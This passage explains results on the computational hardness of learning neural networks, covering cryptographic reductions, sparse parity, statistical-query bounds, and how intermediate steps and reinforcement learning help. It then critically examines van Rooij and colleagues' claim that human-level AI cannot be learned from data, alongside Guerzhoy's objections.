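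A large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so RSA is not the safest basis for such a theorem. Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, instead used two ciphers based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem is to find the shortest step between two grid points when that step is much shorter than all steps in other directions. They proved that an efficient learner for intersections of n^ε halfspaces, for any constant ε > 0, would solve every case of this problem in polynomial time. An intersection of halfspaces is the function computed by a layer of threshold neurons whose outputs feed an AND, as in Blum and Rivest's network. According to Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time improper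 learner exists even for two such neurons.

### From ciphers to ReLU networks

Daniely and Vardi replaced the cipher with a local pseudorandom generator. This is a method for stretching a short secret string of random bits into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number k of the secret bits. Their argument runs as follows:

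1. Pick a secret string of n bits, say 1,000, and a public list of random groups of k positions, say 31,000 of them. A fixed rule turns the k secret bits in each group into one output bit. One candidate rule takes the parity of some of the bits and flips it if most of the others are 1.
2. Treat each group as an input and its output bit as the label. The secret string now plays the part of the unknown weights.
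3. A small network fits these labels perfectly, because it needs at most 2^k parts, each checking for one pattern of secret bits, and k is constant. A learner with a guarantee must therefore predict most of the labels that we hold back for testing.
4. If we replace the labels with coin flips, every program gets about half of the held-back labels wrong.
5. The test error therefore reveals whether the labels came from the generator, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell.

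This rules out an efficient learner for networks with one hidden layer, even if the number of ReLUs grows arbitrarily slowly with the number of inputs n. If the number of ReLUs is fixed at k, Daniely and Vardi need a stronger assumption about a particular generator. Under that assumption, the learner's running time is at least proportional to n^(βk) for some constant β. A published conjecture about the generator would allow β = 1/21, and the bound would then reach n¹⁰ at 210 hidden ReLUs.

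The inputs in these proofs encode groups of positions, unlike ordinary data. Theorists therefore also study Gaussian inputs, in which every number is drawn independently from a bell curve. Daniely and Vardi proved hardness on Gaussian inputs for networks with three layers of ReLUs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved it for two layers in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*.

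Both proofs convert a hard function of bits into a network on Gaussian inputs, where the sign of each input supplies one bit. A ReLU network can't compute the sign exactly because its output can't jump, so the construction uses a steep ramp near zero and makes the network output 0 whenever an input lands on the ramp. We can turn labelled bit strings into labelled Gaussian examples by giving each bit a random size and changing the label where necessary. A learner for the Gaussian network would therefore also learn the function of bits.

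Chen and colleagues took their hard function from a problem called learning with rounding, in which a secret list of numbers determines the label for each input. If the secret is (3, 5) and the input is (2, 7), we compute 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41, take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 9, and round it to one of four levels to get the label. Cryptographers conjecture that when the secret has many more numbers and the divisor is larger, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these labels from random ones. Several proposals for ciphers that resist quantum computers depend on this conjecture.

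The theorem rules out a learner that reaches any requested error ε in time polynomial in the number of inputs and 1/ε, but not one that reaches only a fixed, moderate error. For networks with some larger constant number of layers, Chen and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can reach even a small fixed error. This holds even if the learner can choose any input and see the network's output.

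*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that adding a small Gaussian error to each label is enough to make networks with one hidden layer hard to learn, assuming that a lattice-based problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard.

| Result | Network | Inputs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Threshold neurons, constant number of layers | Any distribution; encrypted messages in the hard case | RSA is secure, or related problems are hard |
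| Klivans and Sherstov | AND of n^ε threshold neurons | Any distribution | A lattice problem is hard in the worst case |
| Daniely and Vardi | One hidden layer, slowly growing number of ReLUs | Any distribution over bit strings | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Daniely and Vardi | Three layers of ReLUs | Gaussian | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers of ReLUs | Gaussian | Learning with rounding is hard |
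| Chen and colleagues | Constant number of layers | Chosen by the learner; error measured on Gaussian inputs | Decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors is hard |
| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | One hidden layer, noisy labels | Gaussian | CLWE is hard |

Every assumption in the table is unproved, and each implies P ≠ NP. Disproving the exponential time hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm that still takes more than polynomial time would not refute them, because that algorithm would not break these ciphers in polynomial time.

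The theorems show that no efficient method can learn every network of the stated size. They do not show whether a particular task, such as recognizing images or imitating human behaviour, is hard. Gaussian inputs lack the structure of pictures and text, and the hard networks in the table are mostly built from cryptographic functions. But Daniely and Vardi proved in earlier work that networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn even when their weights come from a natural random distribution instead of being specially constructed. That proof allows any input distribution and assumes that it is hard to certify that random satisfiability formulas have no solution.

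### A secret set of ten bits

Sparse parity is the standard example of a rule that takes little data to determine but a lot of computation to find. In one version, each input is 100 random bits, and the label records whether the same secret subset of 10 bits contains an odd number of ones. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose those 10 bits.

Identifying the right subset takes few examples. A wrong subset matches each label with probability one half, so it matches all 64 labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. The chance that at least one wrong subset matches all 64 is about one in a million.

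The problem is hard because a nearly correct guess predicts the label no better than a random one. Suppose we guess nine of the ten positions correctly and get one wrong. Our prediction then matches the label exactly when the missing bit equals the wrongly included one, which happens half the time. A guess with no correct positions also matches half the time, so we can't tell from the error that we are getting closer until all ten positions are right.

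At this size, a modern chip could check every subset in seconds or minutes. With 1,000 bits and a secret set of 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets, far more than the 6 × 10³² operations that a year of the world's energy could power.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can find the secret set without exhaustive search. Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with one unknown per bit that records whether the bit belongs to the set. Slightly more than 1,000 examples determine all 1,000 unknowns, and the method finds them with about a billion operations. But it fails if even a small constant share of the labels is wrong, because adding equations together compounds the errors. For noisy sparse parity, every known method takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to the size of the secret set.

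### What gradient descent can measure

Gradient descent averages over examples rather than solving equations, and the statistical-query model describes learners that work this way. Such a learner has no access to individual examples. It queries the average of a bounded function of the input and label, and receives an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) notes that simulating one query with real data generally takes at least about 1/τ² examples.

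For the squared error, the slope for a weight w is the average of

2 × (f(x) − y) × (the rate at which f(x) changes with w),

where f(x) is the network's output and y is the label. The label affects this average only through its product with a function of the input. Queries of this form are called correlational, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes them as the natural match for squared-loss gradients. Sampling a limited number of examples and rounding numbers both add noise to the slopes, which acts like the tolerance.

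With each bit written as +1 or −1, the parity label is the product of the secret bits, and the products for any two different subsets are uncorrelated. Bessel's inequality then implies that, for any query whose values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the possible labels add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, at most a million of the 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets can produce an answer distinguishable from zero. An answer of zero therefore eliminates at most a million candidates, and in the worst case the learner needs about 17 million queries. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries but requires more examples for each one. The number of queries times the number of examples per query stays at roughly 10¹³ or more.

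This lower bound needs no assumption about ciphers or P ≠ NP, because it limits the learner's information instead of its computing time. Chen and colleagues proved a similar unconditional bound for networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs. To learn these networks, a statistical-query learner needs either a super-polynomial number of queries or a tolerance smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. They note that the bound rules out almost all known approaches with provable guarantees for learning neural networks, including noisy gradient descent.

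Daniely and Vardi point out that the model does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, when it examines training points one at a time. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work implies that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity if the network is contrived enough, with an architecture and starting weights that make it carry out Gaussian elimination during training.

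Statistical-query arguments also can't show that a particular parity is hard, since a learner could start with the right answer. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* proves that an ordinary network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations, learns nothing useful about any fixed parity over enough bits.

### Progress that the loss does not show

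*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) trained a variety of neural networks on small sparse-parity problems, where the label is the parity of k secret bits out of n. The networks learned the rule in n^(O(k)) steps, which is close to the statistical-query limit. Their error stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly.

Barak and colleagues found that training steadily strengthens the weights of the secret bits, although this progress doesn't appear in the loss or the error. They therefore reject the explanation that training wanders at random until it finds the secret set.

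An example with five bits and a secret pair shows how this is possible. A ReLU with equal weights on all five bits is on when most of the bits are +1. The slope for each weight depends on the average of label × bit over all examples, with those that leave the neuron off counted as zero. This average is 3/16 for a secret bit and −1/16 for any other bit, so a single step of gradient descent starts to separate the secret bits from the rest, long before the network can predict any labels.

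The difference shrinks quickly as the problem grows. With 101 bits and a secret set of ten, the same calculation gives an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a secret bit and a tenth of that for any other bit. Detecting a signal this small takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ examples. Gradient descent finds the secret set without testing every subset, but it needs at least as much computation as exhaustive search.

### Rules that can be learned in stages

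Some rules over the same ten secret bits are much easier to learn. In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied staircase functions, such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, ending with the product of all ten secret bits.

Here x₁ is correlated with the label by itself, so a learner can find it by testing each of the 100 bits separately. It can then test the products of x₁ with each of the other 99 bits, which reveals x₂, and so on. Finding all ten bits takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 tests, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets for the parity alone. The last term of the staircase is that same parity, but the earlier terms let the learner find its bits one at a time.

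Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz later proposed a measure called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new bits that the learner must discover at once. The staircase has a leap of 1, and a parity of ten bits has a leap of 10. They conjectured that the running time of gradient descent on such functions grows as n to the power of the leap, with an exponent of at least 2, and proved a version of this for some functions of Gaussian inputs under technical conditions. The number of relevant bits is a poor guide to difficulty, because a rule with many relevant bits can be easy to learn if simpler parts of it partly predict the output.

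### Networks with efficient learners

Theorists have also found efficient algorithms for learning some classes of networks, often by restricting the signs of the output weights or the number of neurons. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, no biases and only positive output weights. Its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs d, the number of ReLUs k and 1/ε. Earlier methods for this class took super-polynomial time in k or 1/ε, or required strong assumptions about the hidden weights.

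The algorithm uses the identity

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The linear parts of the ReLUs add up to a single linear function, which the algorithm estimates and subtracts. This leaves a sum of absolute values, each depending on the input's position along one hidden direction. The algorithm finds rough candidates for these directions and refines them over several rounds. In each round, it discards candidates that match no hidden direction and removes near-duplicates, leaving at most k. A convex fit then determines each direction's weight. The result is a linear function plus at most k absolute values. Writing it as a network may take 2k ReLUs, so the learner is improper.

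Positive output weights matter because neurons with opposite signs can cancel each other's effects, leaving a pattern that statistical queries can't detect. For mixed signs, the best running time that Diakonikolas and colleagues report is (dk/ε)^(O(k)), which is polynomial only if k is fixed. Their algorithm uses only correlational queries, and known lower bounds show that no such algorithm can handle mixed signs in polynomial time. It is still unknown whether another method can do so for networks without biases.

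Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka gave an algorithm for learning ReLU networks of any depth, without biases, on Gaussian inputs. Its running time is at most g(k, ε) times a polynomial in d, where k is now the size of the whole network and g is a fixed function. Theorists call this fixed-parameter tractable, because the exponent of d does not grow with k. The factor g can still be enormous; for one hidden layer, it is k to the power of some polynomial in k/ε. Even if that polynomial were k/ε, ten neurons and an error of 0.1 would give a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The algorithm does not contradict the hardness result for networks with two hidden layers, because those networks have biases and grow with the number of inputs.

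### Showing the learner the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if each example includes the intermediate steps. If the secret bits in one example are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the example lists the running parity after each bit (1, 1, 0, 1) instead of only the final answer. Each entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and one new secret bit.

With 100 bits and a secret set of ten, the learner can find the first secret bit by checking which of the 100 bits always equals the first entry. It finds the second by checking which bit, added to the first entry, always gives the second entry. Wrong bits fail on about half the examples. Ten entries require at most 1,000 such checks, so the intermediate steps replace one search among 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets with ten searches among 100 bits.

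*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves a general theorem about tasks that are unlearnable from final answers alone but break down into a polynomial number of simple sub-tasks, each depending on a constant number of earlier results. A neural sequence model can learn these tasks if the training data include the results of the sub-tasks. Earlier theory had only shown cases where learning fails without such intermediate supervision.

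A language model produces text one token at a time and uses its earlier output as input, so it can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2023 Eran Malach proved that even very simple, linear next-token predictors can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data contain a suitable chain of thought. He proposed measuring a task's difficulty partly by the number of intermediate tokens it needs.

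Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied a predictor that produces a chain of steps by applying the same rule at each one. They found that the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the chain, because the rule never changes. They also constructed a simple class of predictors that can represent any efficient computation and that an efficient algorithm can learn from observed chains.

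Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn sparse parity in a single gradient update if it receives the correct intermediate parities at each step. Without intermediate supervision, gradient methods of limited precision need many more updates. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the comparison to the parity of all the input bits, and derives a much better learning bound with a chain of thought than without one.

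These theorems are consistent with the cryptographic ones, even though decryption is also an efficient computation, because the two assume different training data. Recording the intermediate steps of a decryption requires the key, and Eve sees only messages and ciphertexts. Training on Alice's recorded steps would teach the learner to decrypt, but the cipher's security never depended on protecting messages from someone who had seen those steps.

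### Can reinforcement learning find the steps?

Someone has to supply the intermediate steps, and nobody can do that for an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning might avoid this requirement, because the model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat the good ones, which are rewarded.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn every step of a sparse parity in one update if it receives a separate reward for each correct step. But whoever assigns those rewards must know the correct steps, so the rewards are another way of supplying the steps to the transformer.

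*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) considers a more realistic mixture of data. Some training sequences include the running parities between the input bits and the answer, while others omit them. The model trains first on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning.

Suppose that after the first stage the model writes out the steps in 1% of its attempts and always gets those right, while its direct answers are right half the time. Each round of training on only the correct attempts doubles the odds that the model writes out the steps, so after ten rounds it does so in about 91% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning here amplifies a method that the data already contained. The paper proves for simplified linear models that this recipe learns parity efficiently unless the share of worked examples is exponentially small.

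*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a model rewarded only for its final answer. The model is given the links of two separate chains in a graph and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The paper's full title adds that the model learns to reason "only with the right data". The choice of examples matters because a guess between the two ends is right half the time, so a correct answer to a long example is weak evidence that the steps were right. If the starting point is one link from the end, a single correct step always gives the right answer, and the model can reuse that step on longer chains.

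Rewarding the final answer does not help with sparse parity when there are no worked examples or easier cases. A model that uses nine of the ten secret bits gets the same average reward as one that guesses. The gradients used in reinforcement learning are also averages over inputs and labels, so with noise they are subject to the same statistical-query limit as ordinary gradient descent. Adding examples in which the secret set contains only the first bit, then the first two, and so on would create a staircase, so the model could learn one bit at a time.

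Eve has no easier intermediate steps to learn from. She can generate unlimited examples and check every answer, which gives her a perfect reward signal for reinforcement learning. But if the cipher is secure, that isn't enough to discover the steps of decryption in polynomial time.

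## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

The hard functions in the last section mostly come from cryptography, and an AI system could match human abilities without breaking ciphers. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is itself computationally intractable. The claim is ambitious because it covers every learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

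Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She and her co-authors wanted to refute the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable and close. They also wanted to stop colleagues from treating AI systems as models of the mind. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could think in principle, but they deny that anyone could build such a machine in practice by training it on human data.

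### Dr. Ingenia's task

The argument concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can observe what people do in as many situations as time allows, without errors or sampling bias, and has free access to any learning method. If thinking is computation, some program that behaves like a human must exist. Ingenia has to find a program whose behavior is at least slightly close to a human's.

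To state the task precisely, van Rooij and colleagues encode each situation s as a string of n bits, so n measures how complex the situations are. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might display in situation s. A distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs. The AI-by-Learning problem is then as follows:

- Given: a size limit K and a way to draw examples from D.
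- Task: find a program A of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program picks a human-like behaviour in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a random choice would be human-like. Both δ(n) and ε(n) must be non-negligible, which means that they may shrink as situations become more complex, but must stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d when n is large.

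Suppose there are four possible behaviours and exactly one is human-like in each situation. A random choice is then right 25% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to be right only 25.01% of the time. With δ(n) = 1/n, the method may fail in 99 of every 100 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues also let Ingenia limit the search to programs that run in polynomial time. Any difficulty must then come from finding the program rather than running it, so their result would hold even if all human thinking is efficient computation. Real engineers have much worse data than Ingenia, often scraped from the internet without its context. The researchers therefore argue that if Ingenia's task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

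### The proof

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. An instance consists of a number k and a way to draw examples, each of which is an n-bit string with a one-bit label. We know in advance that one of two cases holds:

- Perfect: some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- Chance: no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts the label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

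The problem is to decide which of the two cases holds. With n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, the best short program in the chance case beats a coin flip by at most 3 in 10 billion. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. Sparse parity, from the last section, gives some idea of how this can happen. Its labels look like coin flips to a learner that has found only nine of the ten secret bits.

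Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human cognition. They use it only to derive a contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had an efficient method M for AI-by-Learning. We could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K = k. There are only two behaviours, so a random choice is right half the time.
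2. Run M many times on examples from the given distribution, and keep the program from each run. If M succeeds in 1% of its runs, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%.
3. Test every program on fresh examples. To distinguish 51% accuracy from coin flipping, 100,000 examples are plenty.
4. Answer "perfect" if the most accurate program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, a program that meets Ingenia's standard exists, so M will almost certainly find one in some run. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length can do noticeably better than a coin flip, so none will pass a careful test. All four steps take polynomial time, so an efficient M would contradict Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, which they call the Ingenia Theorem. Like the other hardness results, it depends on an unproved assumption,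 in this case that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

### How the authors explain systems that seem to work

Many AI systems already behave in ways that people find human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that a learner may succeed in simple situations, but that its performance "cannot scale up" because the time and number of examples required become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. Every existing system came from a procedure that finished in a feasible time, so they infer that none of them can have solved AI-by-Learning. In their view, the systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations and are at best "decoys".

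Van Rooij and colleagues support this with studies in which AI systems resembled people on loose tests but not on stricter ones. The studies date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about later systems. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This would be a reasonable inference if the theorem applied to human behaviour, but if it doesn't, the system may have done well on the tests because it is human-like.

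A program can make exponentially many errors and still be highly accurate. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ situations of 100 bits, so a program that is wrong in one in a million of them makes more than 10²⁴ errors. The theorem requires much less accuracy than this, since a program that fails its standard is barely better than a random choice. But the standard concerns how accuracy changes as n grows, so one system's accuracy at a single size can neither meet nor violate it.

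The paper extends the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because people can use each one in an unlimited range of situations. It also rejects building a mind piece by piece, because a way to efficiently learn the parts and efficiently combine them would be an efficient method for the whole, which contradicts the theorem. This argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the theorem's conclusion about the whole.

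In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the argument for an audience of psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the sun would die before anyone created AGI through machine learning, and that the attempt would meanwhile pollute the planet and exploit underpaid workers. Van Rooij said in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that technology companies would not get close to human-level cognition even with astronomical resources.

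The theorem doesn't support a comparison with the lifetime of the sun. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, a method that needs 2ⁿ operations would take more than five billion years once n reaches about 117. But NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that the number of operations grows exponentially, or that the task becomes infeasible at any particular size.

According to a footnote in the preprint, AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks, and the impossibility claim applies only to performance across all domains. Some of the wording in the 2026 article is more cautious than in the preprint. The preprint stated that machine learning would never provide a tractable account of general abilities such as reasoning and communication, while the 2026 article states only that there is no good reason to expect one.

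### Human behaviour is a single distribution

In a 2024 reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. In their description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In their proof, D can be any samplable distribution, meaning one from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, their appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". His later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), lists the reply as a 2026 publication in Computational Brain & Behavior, which also published the original proof.

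The difference matters in the first step of the reduction, where we run M on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples have nothing to do with people. If M works only on human behaviour, it may fail on them, and then steps 2 to 4 reveal nothing about which case holds. These two statements are therefore not the same:

- For every efficient learning method, there is some samplable distribution on which it fails.
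- On the distribution of human behaviour, every efficient learning method fails.

The reduction supports only the first statement, but the claim about AGI requires the second.

For example, the samplable distributions include one in which each situation is an encrypted message and the right behaviour is to state one bit of the original. A method could reproduce human behaviour perfectly and still fail at this. It would then fail at AI-by-Learning as defined in the proof, even though most people can't break ciphers either.

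Guerzhoy argues that the theorem can be read in two ways. If D is arbitrary, the theorem is sound but its name is misleading, because the problem is to learn any efficiently computable rule from examples. Theorists have known since the 1980s that this is intractable under standard assumptions. If D is human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to the problem.

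### The same proof for easy tasks

The proof doesn't rely on any facts about human behaviour, so the same steps can be applied to other things a machine might learn. Guerzhoy points out that they would "prove" that no efficient method can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs described in the section on large networks. Yet neural networks have classified these pictures successfully since 2012.

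ImageNet is an imperfect counterexample because its size is fixed, while the theorem is about how difficulty grows with input size. Guerzhoy's other example, which avoids this problem, is learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A method that adds up the pixels and looks for a cut-off can learn this from a few examples, for pictures of any size. But if we call the pictures situations and the two answers behaviours, the argument of van Rooij and colleagues would imply that this task is intractable too.

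The proof never uses the generality of human thought, so they cannot defend it by answering that image classification is a narrow task whereas human thought can deal with anything. They regard this generality as the reason human cognition is so hard to reproduce. But apart from excluding very simple kinds of program, the proof assumes only that situations are strings of bits, and the reduction involves just two behaviours. A proof that generality makes human behaviour hard to learn would need a step that depends on generality.

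Guerzhoy compares the mistake to concluding that a particular satisfiability (SAT) formula is hard because SAT is NP-complete. Some SAT formulas are easy, including those with at most two parts per clause, called 2-SAT formulas. Making A false in the clause "A or B" forces B to be true, and following such chains, as in the two-slot exam timetable, either produces a solution or exposes a contradiction. Showing that a formula is hard therefore requires examining the formula itself. Guerzhoy argues that the same is true of human behaviour, and adds that he has not shown it to be one of the easy cases.

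This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task sets a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier, but having to succeed on every samplable distribution makes it harder, so the real task could be easier overall.

### Could "samplable" be restriction enough?

Van Rooij defended the paper's choice of distributions on social media in 2023, while it was still a preprint. Guerzhoy reports that both van Rooij and the paper treat it as significant that D must be samplable and so is not completely arbitrary.

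The restriction to samplable distributions excludes artificial ones that no efficient process could produce. If people are computational systems that respond in a reasonable time, human behaviour is samplable, so the proof still covers it. A defender could add that nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour, so Ingenia cannot know which samplable distribution matches it and needs a method that works for all of them.

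Guerzhoy answers that the restriction is far too weak. It permits distributions in which people produce strings that break every rule of grammar, or in which a cryptographic function determines their responses. Real behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and the scenes people respond to have the regularities of natural images. The permitted class includes some distributions that are hard to learn, but this does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

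Ingenia does not have to handle every distribution just because the right one is unknown. An engineer can try a method that suits many kinds of structured data and test the result on new examples. If the method works, it doesn't matter that it would have failed on another distribution. In their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

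### Inductive bias

A learning method's inductive bias makes it suit some distributions better than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit natural images because they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. No method is better than another on average over all possible problems, but for any particular computable rule, some method works well. Guerzhoy argues that a proof that AGI cannot be learned from data would have to show that no inductive bias makes human behaviour learnable. The existing proof does not show this. He considers the proof's error to be a different one, but he expects this omission to obstruct attempts to repair it.

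Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program exists that generates human behaviour. A "learning method" could therefore ignore its data and print this program. If the program fits within the limit K, the method solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost immediately. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but because it exists, the second statement above cannot be literally true. A hardness proof has to involve a whole family of possible distributions, so that the learner cannot have the answer built in.

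According to Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, van Rooij gave a milder version of the claim in a talk, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions are one way to build in inductive bias, and engineers make them whenever they choose an architecture. The qualified theorem therefore can't show that AGI is out of their reach.

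### The limit on program length

The size limit K raises a separate problem, which would remain even if we settled the dispute about distributions. In the chance case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of length at most k predicts the labels. The definition doesn't restrict longer programs, so one of them might predict every label. A learner that may return longer programs could therefore succeed in both cases, and its success wouldn't show which case holds. The reduction doesn't rule out such a learner.

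Extra length could help in the same way that extra neurons help in training. Van Rooij and colleagues interpret K as the available computer memory. They note that Ingenia can buy more memory, but that this creates a new problem with a larger limit, which is also intractable. But intractability only means that some distributions are hard under the new limit, and the one Ingenia cares about may have become easy.

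We can remove the length limit with a stronger assumption, such as Kearns and Valiant's assumption that the RSA cipher is secure. P ≠ NP alone may not be enough. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that if NP problems are easy on average, then a computationally efficient form of inductive inference (predicting what comes next from what came before) is feasible. In Impagliazzo's hypothetical world Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average even though P ≠ NP.

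### Brains exist

Human brains exist, so some physical process has already produced human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy (2026) argues that anyone who believes that, if P ≠ NP, no physical process could do this efficiently must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. We might observe such an event only because we are its result. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP.

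Defenders of the Ingenia Theorem can reply that evolution did not solve Ingenia's problem, because it didn't learn from a record of human behaviour or have to reproduce behaviour specified in advance. Whatever the surviving brains did became human behaviour. The theorem also allows human thinking to be efficient once the right program exists, so the existence of brains does not contradict it.

This reply supports the theorem but not the broader claim in the 2024 paper's abstract that creating human-level cognition is intractable. Evolution did create it, although it took billions of years and engineers may not be able to imitate the process. But Guerzhoy's dilemma is too strict. A problem that is intractable in the worst case can have easy instances, and evolution may have solved one of those, in which case it needed neither P = NP nor extraordinary luck. The dilemma applies only to someone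 who believes that the instance evolution solved is intractable.

Children are a closer comparison than evolution, because they learn language and customs partly from examples of what other people do. They also learn by asking questions and by acting and seeing what happens, and evolution has given their brains a very suitable inductive bias. If thinking is computation, then an efficient method for learning much of human behaviour already exists, at least for situations as complex as those people face. But engineers may not be able to discover that method or find another that works as well.

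### What a repaired proof would need

Hirahara's theorem is not in dispute, and the reduction works if AI-by-Learning covers every samplable distribution. The argument fails when van Rooij and colleagues apply the result to human behaviour. Repairing it would first require defining "human-like" precisely and describing mathematically how people might behave. The description would have to be broad enough that the learner can't have the answer built in, but narrow enough to exclude behaviour no human would show. The proof would then have to translate a hard problem into distributions that fit this description.

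Guerzhoy considers a shorter argument that human behaviour is hard to learn. If people can execute any algorithm, then some of their behaviour is as hard to predict as the output of any program. But people need pen and paper for long calculations. Including what they write down in the data may make the task much easier, as intermediate steps did for parity, while leaving it out may make the task unnatural. No learner can predict a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, but neither can another person. People may also use only known algorithms or similar ones, and the training data could include code for those.

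Ingenia's low standard is another problem for this shortcut, because a program only has to beat chance on average over all situations. If 1% of situations involve unpredictable calculations, the program can guess in those and still succeed by doing slightly better than chance in the other 99%. A proof based on rare hard cases would therefore need a higher standard, such as human-like behaviour in nearly every situation. That result would be weaker, because it would not rule out a system that fails only in the rare hard cases.

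The proof would also have to address typical cases instead of the worst one, and recent theory offers some tools for this. Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* proves that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate, within a certain factor, how short a program for predicting data can be. This connects average-case hardness to program length, but not to human data. Their work on inductive inference also characterizes the distributions of sequences that an efficient algorithm can learn to predict, using prequential compression, which shortens a sequence by predicting each item from the earlier ones. A proof based on this criterion would have to show that no efficient method can compress records of human behaviour well enough.

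Nobody has proved that human-level AI can or cannot be learned from data. Guerzhoy says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Learning human behaviour could still require more data or computation than anyone can supply. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves it is possible.

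## How much more compute does each gain in performance cost?

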